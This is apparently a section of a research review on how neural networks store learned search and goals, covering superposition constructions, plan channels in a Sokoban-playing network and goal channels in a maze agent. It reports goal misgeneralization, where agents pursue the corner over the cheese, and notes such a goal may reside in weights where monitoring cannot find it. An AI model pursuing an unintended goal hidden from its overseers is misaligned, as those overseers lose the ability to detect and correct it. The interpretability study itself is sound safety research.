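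They also find that the best method depends on the influence of each input feature, meaning the number of outputs it affects. Their main method sends each input to overlapping groups of neurons set aside for the outputs that depend on it. This works when every input has low influence, but inputs with high influence need other methods. A variable such as the score of the best plan so far could affect the comparison of every new candidate, so it would probably have high influence as well as being always active.

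### Packing whole circuits into one network

An AND is a very small piece of a search, but Apollo Research's *Circuits in Superposition* (2024) extends the idea to whole networks. It describes how a large network could do the work of T small ones with unrelated tasks, if only k of them receive an input at a time. If each small network has w weights, the large one needs about k·T·w weights, ignoring logarithmic factors. The number of small networks that fit therefore depends on the large network's number of weights rather than its number of neurons.

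The small networks interfere with each other in two ways. Their directions overlap in the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer reads from and adds to, so an active network slightly changes the inputs of the others. They also share neurons, and two active networks may need the same neuron to take different values. The construction deals with the second problem by copying each neuron of a small network onto many neurons of the large one and averaging the copies.

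The post now carries a note that some of its mathematics is wrong. The noise would grow too much from layer to layer. *Circuits in Superposition 2* corrects this with a construction for a plain network without a residual stream. The network has D neurons per layer and contains T circuits, each d neurons wide, of which at most z are active on any input. The construction relies on four assumptions:

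- z is much smaller than D/d.
- The neurons of an inactive circuit output exactly zero.
- A small amount of noise does not switch an inactive circuit on.
- The weights of different circuits are uncorrelated.

The noise then builds up in two stages. In the first layer, the active circuits leak into the inactive ones. If the signal has size 1, the squared noise in each inactive circuit is about z·d/D. In the next layer, the inactive circuits leak back into the active ones. There are about T of them, and each passes on a fraction d/D of its squared noise, which gives z·T·d²/D². This happens again at every layer, so by layer l an active circuit has an error of about

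√((l−1) · z · T · d² / D²)

Without suppression, the error would be multiplied by about √(T·d/D) at every layer. The ReLU prevents this because the neurons of an inactive circuit have inputs at or below zero, where small amounts of noise don't affect their output. Noise can therefore pass only through neurons that an active circuit is using. If the errors have to stay small on every possible input, the network can hold at most about D²/(z²·d²) circuits, ignoring logarithmic factors.

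*Rotations in Superposition* tests the construction on a network with hand-set weights. The network contains 557 circuits, each four neurons wide, in layers of 1,000 neurons, which would hold only 250 such circuits without sharing. Each circuit repeatedly rotates a point in a plane by its own fixed angle, but only when an on-off signal activates it. With one circuit active, all 557 did better than guessing for the first two rotations. With two active, all of them did so for only one rotation, and with three active, at least one circuit failed immediately. The average circuit lasted three rotations or more.

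The errors also grew faster than the formula predicts. Once the noise became large enough, it switched on neurons that should have been silent, and these let through more noise. In a reply to readers, one of the researchers says that the theory works when T·(d/D)² is below 0.004. For this network, that means fewer than 250 circuits, which would fit without sharing neurons. The researchers expect wider networks to leave more room, but their experiment does not show this.

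### What an always-active circuit costs

Adding an always-active circuit to a network that otherwise runs one circuit at a time is roughly equivalent to going from one active circuit to two in this experiment. The formulas can extend this comparison to larger networks. The calculation below is not in the literature, and it assumes that the network has a single search procedure, which is uncertain for feed-forward networks.

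The number of active circuits, z, appears twice in the limit D²/(z²·d²). It appears once because every active circuit leaks noise. It appears again because more active circuits means more possible combinations, and hence a greater chance that one of these combinations produces an unusually large error. An always-active circuit leaks noise but adds no new combinations. If z counts only the other active circuits, and the search is as wide as g of them, the limit becomes

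D² / (z · (z + g) · d²)

Sharing neurons with the search therefore leaves the other circuits a fraction z/(z + g) of their original room, whereas giving the search g·d neurons of its own would leave them a fraction (1 − g·d/D)².

Suppose a layer has 100,000 neurons, its ordinary circuits are each 10 neurons wide, and 20 circuits are active at a time. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the layer has room for 250,000 ordinary circuits. The table shows how much of that room different circuits would take up.

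| Circuit | Places taken if it shares neurons | Places taken if it has its own neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Rarely active, 10 neurons wide | 1 | 50 |
| Always active, 10 neurons wide | 11,900 | 50 |
| Always active, 100 neurons wide | 83,300 | 500 |
| Always active, 1,000 neurons wide | 208,300 | 5,000 |

Dedicated neurons are wasteful for a rarely active circuit, because they sit idle most of the time. An always-active circuit never leaves its neurons idle, and if it shares them, it interferes with the other circuits on every input. Dedicated neurons are better for such a circuit whenever all the active circuits together, including the search, need less than half of the layer. The construction already assumes that they need much less than that, so within this framework a search that runs on every input should get its own neurons.

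The search would also benefit from dedicated neurons. The ReLU protects a circuit from noise only while the circuit is inactive, so a search that runs on every input would pick up noise at every layer if it shared neurons. A short circuit that looks up a fact might finish before the noise mattered, but a search over many steps would not.

This result is tentative because the constants are unknown and the formulas describe one construction, not the best possible one. The calculation also treats the search as independent of other circuits, but a real search has to read features they compute and pass its results to them. Dedicated neurons would not protect the search from interference in the residual stream, where it would need dedicated dimensions too.

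The calculation would not apply to a language model that searched only when reading a chess game, because its search circuit would rarely be active and so would be well suited to sharing neurons. Even in a network that always searches, only part of the procedure may run on every input. A small circuit that compares scores could always be active and have its own neurons, while the circuits that work out the effects of particular moves could each be active on few inputs and share neurons.

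The argument also depends on the network being short of room. *Rotations in Superposition* reports very early results from splitting the weights of GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model, into independent parts. The model rarely seemed to have more of these parts than neurons in a layer, and one of the researchers doubts that any current model comes close to the theoretical limit. If a network has room to spare, training puts little pressure on it to pack circuits tightly, but letting a search overlap with those circuits also does less harm. In that case, the random starting weights might determine which neurons the search shares.

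### Do trained networks share neurons this way?

These constructions show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. The evidence on training comes mostly from small networks. In an early example reviewed by Shi and colleagues, Elhage and colleagues trained a network to output the absolute values of more features than it had neurons. When the features were sparse, several neurons contributed to each output. Where one neuron wrongly raised an output, another lowered it, and the final ReLU set any negative result to zero.

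A later series of experiments is more contentious. According to Shi and colleagues, Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons in 2025 to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse features. Its loss was lower than that of a network that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the other 50. Braun and colleagues took this as evidence that their network was computing more functions than it had neurons.

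In 2026, Bhagat and colleagues found another explanation for the network's advantage. The network had a fixed random encoding of the features and a connection that carried its input past the neurons. Together these changed the task by mixing small amounts of the other features into the correct output for each feature. When the researchers removed this mixing, the advantage disappeared, even in a network first trained with it. The results came from single training runs without error bars, and they could not fully explain how the network used the mixing.

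Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then trained a network on the task without the mixing, also in 2026. With squared error as the loss, it handled half of the features and ignored the rest, as a network without superposition would. When they raised the errors to the fourth power instead, the network spread its errors almost evenly over all 100 features. Each feature used 5 to 7 of the 50 neurons, and each neuron handled 10 to 12 features. When the researchers moved one feature's pattern of activity onto the neurons of another, the strongest output moved to the other feature in every pair they tried. The outputs averaged only about 81% of the correct size, but the loss was 28 times lower than when a network handles only half of the features.

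The two results differ because a fourth-power loss penalizes large errors much more heavily than small ones, so ignoring a feature raises the loss sharply. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, found a similar effect in 400 small trained networks. With the fourth-power loss, a simple linear readout was guaranteed to recover every feature with about 4 features active in the narrowest networks and about 10 in the widest. With squared error, recovery was guaranteed for at most one active feature. These are worst-case figures, so the readout may handle more active features on typical inputs.

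Other evidence suggests that training can find some of the theory's methods. Adler and colleagues, in a 2025 paper that Shi and colleagues review, found signs of separate channels for different outputs in small networks trained on ANDs. *Circuits in Superposition 2* mentions unfinished experiments in which circuits spread over many neurons in a network with one computing layer. When the researchers added noise to the inputs to imitate earlier layers, each circuit used only a few neurons. This agrees with the theory that sharing neurons over many layers requires each circuit to use a small group of them.

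None of the reported experiments mixes one always-active feature with rare ones, so the table's prediction remains untested. With squared error, there is some reason to expect it to hold. As in the storage calculations, ignoring an always-active feature that varies would add far more to the loss than ignoring an equally important rare one, so training would probably give it neurons first. The outcome is harder to guess with fourth-power error, because features then share neurons even though each could have been given its own or dropped.

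## A Sokoban player that keeps its plans in separate channels

The formulas above suggest that a search running on every input should get its own dimensions and neurons, but they can't show what training does when it produces a real search. The most detailed case is a recurrent network that plays the puzzle Sokoban. Researchers have traced its planning down to individual weights and found that its plans sit largely in channels of their own. But the network had plenty of room, which makes this weaker evidence for the prediction.

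### The puzzle and the network

In Sokoban, the player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull a box, so one push into a corner can make a level impossible to finish. The levels in this research are ten squares by ten, including an outer wall, and contain four boxes and four targets.

*An investigation of model-free planning* (2019) introduced the architecture, called the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. Its designers did not build in any particular planning algorithm. They relied on a large, flexible network learning to plan through ordinary reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network to earn more reward. The network has no separate model of the game in which to try out moves.

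In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained the copy whose internals later work examined. It earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box it put on a target, and lost 0.1 for every move. After two billion moves of training, it solved 76.6% of medium-difficulty levels and 42.8% of hard ones. It did better with extra computation, solving 81.3% of the medium levels and 49.7% of the hard ones when it had to stay still for six steps at the start of each level.

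This copy is a DRC(3,3), meaning that it has three layers and runs through them three times per move. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel holds one number for every square of the board, so a square has 96 numbers across the three layers. To update a square, a layer applies the same weights to the three-by-three block around it, wherever that block lies. The network carries its channels over from one move to the next, so it can keep working on a plan while it plays.

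On every square, each channel has four gates, which are numbers that control what the channel stores and passes on. The gates i, j, f and o combine as follows:

c = f · c_old + i · j

h = o · tanh(c)

Here c is an internal memory, h is the hidden state that the other layers read, and tanh maps a number to the range from −1 to 1. Every product multiplies two numbers from the same channel on the same square. Replacing the channels with mixtures of one another would change the result, so the channels form a privileged basis. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* focuses on h because replacing c with its average at the start of each move lowered the solve rate by only 21%, but doing the same to h left the network unable to solve any level.

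### Moves stored where they will happen

The researchers examined all 96 channels by hand and found that many of them record future moves on the squares where those moves will take place. A strong value in a "box down" channel means that the agent, the figure that the network controls, will at some point push a box down from that square. One can read the plan for a box by starting at the box and following the directions from square to square.

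| Group | What the channels hold | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | Direction of a future push from this square | 20 |
| Agent movement | Direction of a future step from this square | 10 |
| Combined path | Two or more of these directions together | 29 |
| Next action, local | The agent's next move, on the agent's square | 4 |
| Next action, pooled | The agent's next move, on every square | 4 |
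| Entity | Mainly targets, sometimes boxes or the agent | 8 |
| No label | No clear pattern | 21 |

The first three groups make up the 59 path channels. The researchers give two reasons why the network has 20 box channels rather than one for each of the four directions. A plan can spread only one square each time a layer runs, so copies in several layers let it spread several squares per move. The network also uses separate channels for near and distant moves. Seven of the 20 channels are long-term, covering pushes roughly 10 to 50 moves ahead, while the others cover about the next 10.

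Separate short-term and long-term channels are useful when different boxes have to cross the same square in different directions. If the agent will push one box right from a square now and another down from it later, the short-term channel stores the first push and a long-term channel stores the second. The active "right" channel suppresses the short-term "down" channel through its j gate. Once the agent has made the first push, the suppression ends and the second push moves into the short-term channel.

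### How a plan grows, competes and backs out

Suppose a box's target is below it and to the right, with open floor in between, so that pushing the box down first is as good as pushing it right first. Filters that detect boxes and targets start the plan by activating a few squares next to each. Small blocks of weights called plan extension kernels then lengthen these fragments. One kernel copies a "box right" activation onto the next square to the right, extending the path forward from the box. Another copies the activation one square to the left, extending a path backward from the target. These weights encode the fact that pushing a box right moves it one square right.

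Other kernels pass activation from the channels for one direction to those for another, which lets a path turn. Their weights are smaller, so paths tend to run straight until something blocks them. At walls and targets, the filters and the entity channels add negative values that stop the path from extending further.

In this example, both routes are already visible at nearly equal strength after the first few layers. On each square, the short-term box channel for each direction strengthens itself and suppresses the others, so the slightly stronger route wins within the first couple of moves. When the researchers removed the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active. This competition doesn't involve the long-term channels, so plans for later moves remain.

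The same kernels let the network abandon a dead end. In one 20-by-20 test level, a path growing backward from the target went straight at a junction, turned, and ran into a wall. The wall produced a strong negative value, which the extension kernels carried back along the path. This weakened the path until the other branch, which led to the box, took over. When the researchers forced the value at the wall to be positive, the network never abandoned the path, and its plan went through the wall.

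They then searched 512 levels for cases where a planned move next to a square with a negative value lost more than half its strength in a single step. Making the negative value positive prevented the loss in 85% of cases for long-term channels, but in only 49% for short-term ones. They say this is because negative values in short-term channels also come from competition between routes and from rules that keep boxes from getting stuck.

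Once a box has a path, the agent-movement channels copy that path, shifted by one square because the agent must stand behind a box to push it. They also work out the agent's route to the box. The next-action channels pick the move for the agent's current square, and the final layers turn it into the network's output. The new picture of the board then cancels the part of the plan that the agent has just carried out.

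### Testing the channels

A label based on looking at a channel might be wrong, or the channel might not affect what the network does. The researchers therefore erased what a group of channels had carried over from the previous move, while letting the network recompute what it could from the board and the remaining channels. Erasing the 59 path channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. Because the groups differ in size, they also erased 37 path channels chosen at random, which lowered the solve rate by 41.3%, about four times the drop from erasing the 37 other channels.

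This is good evidence that the path channels hold the network's long-term plan. The other 37 channels may still be important, because the test removes only memory. Target positions are visible on the board at every move, so the network can rebuild the entity channels immediately. The next-action channels hold nothing that has to last.

A second experiment edited channels at 10,000 points in play to make the agent change its next move. Editing the pooled next-action channels succeeded 99.7% of the time, which is unsurprising because the output depends directly on them. Editing the box-movement channels succeeded 86.3% of the time. Editing the agent-movement channels succeeded only 53.2% of the time, which the researchers attribute to including moments when the agent was pushing a box, because these channels have no influence then.

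On boards much larger than those in training, a plan fades as it grows, and the network fails. The researchers used what they had learned to fix this. Multiplying the weights that update the hidden state by 1.2 let the network solve a 40-by-40 version of the dead-end level. The paper's main text gives the factor for a board of this size as 1.4, but according to the appendix, that factor left the plan stuck in a loop. To run the network on bigger boards at all, the researchers had to replace its final layers, which accept only one board size, with a small classifier. The result still supports their account of the kernels, since they predicted which weights would make plans reach further.

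Most of these results come from one trained network. To check others, the researchers wrote an automatic test that labels a channel by how well it predicts future moves, and applied it to four networks trained from different random starting weights. By this test, each network had between 28 and 36 planning channels, both short-term and long-term. Each also had extension kernels that resembled those in the original, and most showed the competition between directions. On the original network, the test's labels matched the hand-made ones only moderately, so the exact counts are rough, but the pattern does not seem to be an accident of one training run.

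### What probes had already found

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans in a DRC(3,3) they had trained separately for 250 million moves. They used linear probes, simple classifiers that predict something from a network's activations. For each square, one probe predicted which way the agent would next push a box off it, if at all. Another predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square. Each probe's input was only the 32 memory values that one layer held for that square.

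These probes did far better than probes that saw only the board. Adding the values from the eight neighbouring squares barely improved them, which suggests that the network stores the plan for each square at that square. When Bush and colleagues drew the predictions on the board, they saw paths growing from boxes and targets at the same time, and sometimes a better path replacing an earlier one. Holding the agent still for five moves gave the network 15 more passes through its layers, and the predictions became more accurate over those passes.

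To test whether the plans affected behaviour, they designed levels with a short route and a long one, then added the probes' directions to the activations to push the network towards the long route. This worked in 90% to 99% of attempts for the agent's own path, depending on the layer, and in 56% to 81% for a box's path. Random directions of similar size worked at most about a third of the time.

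A probe can weight all 32 values in any proportion, so its success doesn't reveal whether the plan lies in a few channels or is spread over all of them. The channel analysis showed that the network of Taufeeque and colleagues keeps its plan in separate channels. The researchers who did this analysis also argue that probes are less effective for changing behaviour because they partly pick up channels that merely correlate with the plan. The evidence for this is strong for agent moves, where editing channels succeeded 53.2% of the time and editing along a probe's directions succeeded 20.7% of the time. For box moves, the most important part of the plan, the rates were 86.3% and 82.5%, with overlapping margins of error. The channels for box moves are therefore much easier to interpret than the probes but barely better for changing behaviour.

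The closest thing to a replication from 2026 is *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026), which concerns the probes. Du and Chung gave groups of AI agents a trained Sokoban network and asked whether it formed plans, without giving them the original paper or internet access. On average, the agents recovered 8.33 of 11 findings from Bush and colleagues. They did best at finding plans with probes and did not discover that the network plans in both directions. The language models behind the agents might have seen the original paper in training, though simpler systems built on the same models recovered at most about a fifth of the findings. Chung is also an author of the original study, and the list of findings does not cover path channels.

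*Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) trained new Sokoban players and compared the rewards they earned. Under a small computing budget, the best network had four layers if it carried its state from move to move and eight if it didn't. This is consistent with a network extending the same plan over many moves, but it doesn't show how the new networks store that plan.

### Which parts of the search have their own channels

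The search state comes closest to having dedicated channels. Thirty channels carry box or agent moves in a single labelled direction, and erasing the path channels causes most of the damage. But another 29 channels combine directions. In one of them, a square's value falls when the agent will soon push a box down from it, and rises when the agent will step down or push a box up. Some channels with a single label are also mixed. According to the researchers' notes, one "agent down" channel is negative where the agent will step down and positive where it will step up, much like the opposite pairs in the toy networks.

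Beyond the 59 path channels, some unlabelled channels also appear to carry parts of the plan. When the researchers predicted the unlabelled channels' values from the board and future moves, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.40 with the true values, compared with 0.16 when they used the board alone.

None of this proves that the plan is in superposition. Up and down moves can share a channel and still have separate directions in the 96-dimensional space, because other channels carry them separately. To settle the question, someone would have to measure how much the directions for different moves overlap, which the published channel counts don't show.

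Some channels have different uses at different times. One marks the agent's square on the first pass of a move and, by the last pass, signals across the whole board that the next move is to the left. The network can reuse a channel this way without interference, but someone who looked at only one pass would miss one of its uses.

**The objective** is much harder to locate. Target positions have their own channels, although some of the eight entity channels also mark boxes or the agent. The rest of the objective, that boxes belong on targets, is built into the weights of the filters that start paths at the targets. A plan's value has no separate channel either. The strength of a path's activations serves as its score, so the same numbers encode both the plan and its value.

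This may explain why Taufeeque and colleagues had earlier failed to train probes to find the value of each plan. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not search by generating several plans and choosing the one with the highest value. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, a later paper by several of the same researchers, does find competing routes, with a learned measure of their value. If that measure was simply the strength of the plan, a probe for a separate score would have had little to detect.

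The value that the network learned also differs from its reward. Each move reduces the reward by 0.1 points, so a short path should score higher than a long one. The researchers tested this by starting the network with two unfinished paths, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each ending two squares from the target. The network chose the longer path because its activations were stronger when it reached the target. When the long path ended three squares away instead, the network chose the short one. The network usually takes the shorter route only because that route connects first, so no value in any channel represents this preference.

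Whether the network is a mesa-optimizer, as the researchers claim, depends on how strictly one reads the requirement that it explicitly represent its objective. The network compares plans and favours some of them, which is enough for learned search in the broad sense. But part of its objective exists only in its weights and part only as the strength of its plans, so the network has no separate representation of it.

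The search procedure consists of kernels spread over all three layers, and the same kernels extend good paths and prune bad ones. The kernels are easy to follow because they connect channels that people can label. The researchers estimate that competition between directions was in place after about 19 million moves of training, less than 1% of the total. They don't yet explain how the network switches between boxes, or why a small change to an obstacle can alter which plan it chooses.

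The search also seems to include a few quantities that are always active, which in theory should have their own dimensions. According to the notes, a value in one channel stays constant for the first half of a level and then rises steadily, perhaps tracking time or the expected reward. It sits on a single square that seems to be part of the outer wall, where no path can go. In another channel, the values on the outer wall rise as the level goes on. If the notes are right, the network stores these quantities in channels that also hold plans, but on squares that plans never use.

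### Room to spare

Plans in this network are sparse, even though the network never stops planning. The playable area has 64 squares, so there are 256 combinations of a square and a push direction. If each of the four boxes travels eight squares, the plan includes at most 32 of these combinations, or one in eight. According to the two-feature calculation for toy networks, if dimensions are scarce, features active this often should share a dimension unless one matters more than 15 times as much as the other. The box moves have their own channels anyway, so density can't be the reason for the separation.

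A likelier reason is that dimensions were not scarce. The researchers described the 96 channels with only 17 features, five for what is on the board and 12 for future moves. The network probably represents more than that, but it uses 20 channels for the four directions of pushing, which suggests that it had channels to spare. It also only has to play Sokoban, whereas a language model has to store its plans alongside everything else it represents.

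Convolution makes the task easier still. Each square has its own copy of the channels, so the network needs one feature for "a box will go left from here" instead of one per square. A network that encoded the whole board in a single list of numbers would need to represent all 256 pushes in that list.

Storing information over time could have used up this room. Shi and colleagues review experiments on recurrent networks that have to reproduce their inputs after a delay. Such a network must track how old each feature is, so storing d features for a delay of τ steps takes d(τ + 1) places. With a two-dimensional state, the number of features the networks kept fell from five with no delay to one at delays of three steps or more. A Sokoban plan that recorded the exact timing of eight kinds of move, four for boxes and four for the agent, over the next 50 steps would need 400 places per square, over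 four times what the network has. The network avoids this by distinguishing only near moves from distant ones, and the order of the moves follows from the path itself.

The gates explain why planned moves line up with single channels. The network's first layers have no gates or other nonlinear functions. Instead of interpreting the weights there one by one, the researchers multiplied them through to the gates of the later layers, which made the filters for boxes and targets visible. Without gates, finding the plan's dimensions would probably have required probes or a similar tool.

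A network with fewer channels would be a better test of whether learned search stays in dedicated dimensions when channels are scarce. Taufeeque and colleagues also trained a version with one layer and one pass per move, which has 32 channels instead of 96. It solves only 28.1% of medium levels, yet probes found plans in it too. Nobody has reported whether those plans are still in separate channels.

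## A maze agent that stores its goal in a few channels

The Sokoban network's plans were easy to find, but much of its objective lay in its weights. Researchers found the opposite case in a network that steers a mouse through mazes towards cheese. In one layer, 11 of the 128 channels track the cheese's location, and the researchers could often send the mouse elsewhere by editing them. But nobody has shown that this network searches, and the cheese is only one of the goals that guide it.

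### A mouse that learned the corner

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained the agent to demonstrate goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one its training rewarded. In training, the mouse earned a reward for reaching the cheese, which was always in the top-right corner, so going to the cheese and going to the corner earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the cheese, the mouse ignored it and ran to the corner. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), which rebuilds this maze, traces the idea to a navigation task that Hubinger proposed in 2019.

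Langosco and colleagues also gave a formal test for goal misgeneralization. An agent passes if it earns little reward but still behaves more like something that pursues a reward than like a fixed policy with no goal. The test uses only behaviour, so an agent can pass without representing a goal anywhere.

They then trained more agents with the cheese placed at random in a larger region around the corner. The larger the region, the more often the agent found cheese placed anywhere in the maze, although it kept relying on the corner until the region was quite large. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines the agent whose cheese was always in the top-right five-by-five squares during training. This agent has 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million weights. It sees a picture of the whole maze and has no memory, so it must work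 out where to go afresh at every move.

Mini and colleagues tested the agent on about 5,000 mazes in which the cheese lay outside the training region and the mouse had to choose between a path to the cheese and a path to the corner. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, and in some it went to neither. Three distances predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether it would reach the cheese: the distance from the cheese to the corner, the number of steps from the fork to the cheese, and the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese. The effect of straight-line distance is odd, because only the number of steps affects how soon the mouse gets its reward.

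### Finding the channels

In an earlier post with the same title (2023), the team describes how they found the channels. They first ran the network on the same maze with and without cheese and called the difference in activations the cheese vector. When they subtracted this vector from the network's activations throughout the maze, the mouse mostly ignored the cheese, but adding it had little effect. Grietzer then looked through the channels that the vector affected and noticed that channel 55 had positive values where the cheese was and negative values elsewhere.

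Channel 55 belongs to a layer about halfway through the network. The layer has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers covering the maze, for a total of 32,768 activations. The researchers moved the cheese around and picked out by eye 11 channels that followed it. When Grietzer set channel 55 alone to zero, the mouse's pursuit of the cheese weakened reliably but only slightly, as one would expect if other channels carried the same information.

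Mini and colleagues tested what the 11 channels do by replacing their activations with those from a different maze. If the channels carry only the location of the cheese, the swap should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. Across 200 mazes, the swap changed the mouse's most likely move at the fork in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place, and in 40% when it was somewhere else.

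A second measure gave weaker support. The researchers averaged the change in the mouse's move probabilities over whole mazes and compared the 11 channels with 11 chosen at random.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The location of the cheese matters for the cheese-tracking channels and not for the others, which fits the hypothesis. But even when the cheese hadn't moved, replacing the cheese-tracking channels changed the mouse's behaviour more than replacing the others did. The researchers suspect this is because they had picked channels with unusually large effects. The average also doesn't show whether the behaviour changed mostly at a few important forks or slightly throughout the maze. Still, the cheese-tracking channels probably carry something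 besides the location of the cheese.

### Redirecting the mouse

In the simplest edit, Mini and colleagues set one activation in channel 55 to +5.5 and left the other 32,767 unchanged. The mouse often ignored the cheese and headed for the part of the maze that this activation covers. The edit worked best when the targeted location was near the path from the mouse's starting point in the bottom left to the top-right corner, and was less reliable farther away. In some mazes it did not change the mouse's most probable route.

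To measure reliability, the researchers removed the cheese, aimed the edit at each square in turn and calculated the probability of each move on the direct path to that square. They took the geometric mean of these probabilities to compare long and short paths. In 13-by-13 mazes, this mean averaged 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone, and 0.695 when they set one activation to +1.0 in each of the 11 channels.

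These figures are not success rates. If the mouse made the right move with probability 0.647 at each of ten steps, it would go straight to the target about 1.3% of the time, and with probability 0.695 about 2.6% of the time. The true rates are probably higher, because some squares are much easier to reach than others and the mouse can recover from a wrong turn. In the comments on the earlier post, one of the researchers guessed that in the largest mazes the edits would work about 50% of the time for the top left and 14% for the bottom right, but had not run the statistics.

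Putting real cheese on the target square attracted the mouse more strongly than any of the edits did. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has other cheese-seeking circuits that they didn't find.

### Eleven channels and one dimension

A feature meaning "the cheese is here" is sparse, even though the network needs the cheese's location at every move. The cheese covers roughly one of the grid's 256 positions, so on average the feature is active at a given position about 0.4% of the time. As with the Sokoban plans, density therefore can't explain why the network stores the cheese's location in readable channels.

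The more likely reasons are the same as for the Sokoban player's plans. The layer has 128 channels for a picture that contains only walls, a mouse and a piece of cheese, and the next block of layers begins with a ReLU, which makes the channels a privileged basis. No one has tested either explanation on this network.

Two results suggest that the 11 channels don't form a single dedicated dimension, as they would if they all rose and fell in fixed proportion. According to the earlier post, editing channel 42 affected the mouse only in certain parts of the maze, while channels 55 and 88 had broader effects, and later layers seem to use channels 42 and 55 very differently. Editing all 11 channels also worked better than editing channel 55 alone, even though the total change was smaller, with a length of about 3.3 (11 perpendicular edits of size 1) compared with 5.5 for the single edit.

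If later layers read a single direction, a large enough change to channel 55 should have the same effect as changing all 11 channels. But Mini and colleagues found that editing more channels helped even when they made the single-channel edit larger. Very large edits may disrupt the network in other ways, so this isn't conclusive. Here too, only measuring how far the directions overlap would settle this. The published tests show only that several channels carry the location of the cheese and that none of them is essential.

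### Where the cheese is and whether to want it

Mini and colleagues call the 11 channels a goal representation. A commenter on the earlier post objected that channel 55 may simply encode the agent's belief about where the cheese is. Moving the cheese should change that belief, and changing the belief would redirect the mouse without changing what it wants. One of the researchers replied that he defined the motivation to seek cheese as whatever part of the computation attracts the mouse to a place that tracks the cheese, which includes channel 55. He added that the parts of any motivation will look mechanical when examined one at a time. The commenter accepted this but doubted that editing beliefs would control a more capable agent, whose plans might not follow from its beliefs in any simple way.

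The experiments favour the commenter's description of channel 55. When the researchers copied in activations from a maze where the cheese was far from the corner, the mouse ignored the location they indicated, just as it often ignored real cheese there. The channels therefore specify a location, and something else determines whether the mouse goes to it. *High-level interpretability* (2023) makes an argument that could reconcile the two views: an agent's objective must contain information about the outcome it aims for and, in a complex environment, about the current situation, such as where the cheese is. On this account, the 11 channels hold one part of an objective.

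Nobody has located the other ingredients. The team made a vector for the top-right corner by comparing a maze with a version in which the mouse could reach a higher point. Adding the vector drew the mouse towards the corner, but subtracting it did not make the mouse less likely to go there. The network may have no representation of the corner that an edit could remove. Since the reward was always near the corner in training, the network could have built a tendency to go there into its weights, as it could any goal that never changes. This is a guess, but if it is right, it would create a problem for anyone monitoring the network. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* expresses the hope that identifying a model's goal directly will help people correct goal misgeneralization. In the maze agent, however, researchers have found only the goal its designers intended, not the part that misleads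 the mouse.

The maze network also may not search. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* (2023) examines its last convolutional layer, where some channels seem to mean "go up" or "go right". The study looked at forks where channel 121, an "up" channel, had high total activation. When the cheese was in the training region, the mouse almost always went up, and the cheese was almost always in that direction. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went up 95% of the time, but the cheese was in that direction only 39% of the time. In mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, setting channel 121 to zero raised how often the mouse found it from 40% to 52%.

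The author hypothesizes that many such components each push the agent towards a move, some towards the cheese and some towards the corner, and that the final layers add up these contributions. If so, the final layers would choose between moves without comparing plans. The earlier layers must still work out which way leads to the cheese, and they might use search to do it, but no one has checked whether they do.

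### Several goals in the same channels

We learn little about how a network would store a choice between goals from a mouse with one kind of cheese. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, which summarises a master's thesis from the University of Cape Town, extends the work to a game called Heist, where the agent has to collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, before it can reach a gem. The network is smaller, with five convolutional layers.

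The study put each of the four objects in turn at the end of the same corridor. The same channels responded to all four, and only the strength of their response differed. As the agent moved along the corridor, the channels' values for different objects had an average correlation of 0.96 in one layer and 0.93 in another. Changing the strength of the activations also changed which object the agent went to. In a maze with no locks, the agent normally went to the blue key first 93% of the time. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer sent it to the green key 94% of the time, and subtracting 5.8 sent it to the red key 52% of the time.

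Negative values in these channels cover the parts of the maze that the agent still has to visit, and they fade as it collects each object. Setting them to zero in three of a maze's four arms sent the agent to the remaining arm every time. This is stronger evidence than the results from adding constants, because zero lies within the channels' normal range.

Only one of the four targets is current at a time, so a single quantity with several levels can indicate which one it is without interference. The network stored the targets this way, although four are few enough that each might have had its own dimension. The author also trained sparse autoencoders on two of the layers, with dictionaries four times the size of the layer. If the network had stored the targets in superposition, the autoencoders should have separated them. Instead, the dictionary entries responded to several targets at different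 strengths, much as the channels did.

An investigator looking for a "green key" channel in the later layers would therefore not find one, even though simple classifiers given all the values in a later convolutional layer identified the current target with 97% to 99% accuracy. These findings come from one small network, mostly at one point in its training, and the author hasn't tested whether they hold in larger networks.

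*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studies agents' preferences through their behaviour alone. Brown and Young trained 108 agents to find objects of a particular shape and colour in small mazes, most of them on one goal and then a second. After training, they offered each agent 276 pairs of objects, most of which it had never seen together, and scored every object based on the agent's choices. For new pairs, the scores correctly predicted in 89.73% of cases which object the agent would reach more often. Agents also kept some preference for features of their first goal after training on the second. This fits a guess in *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* that the mouse first learned to seek the corner, and that training stopped before it lost the habit.

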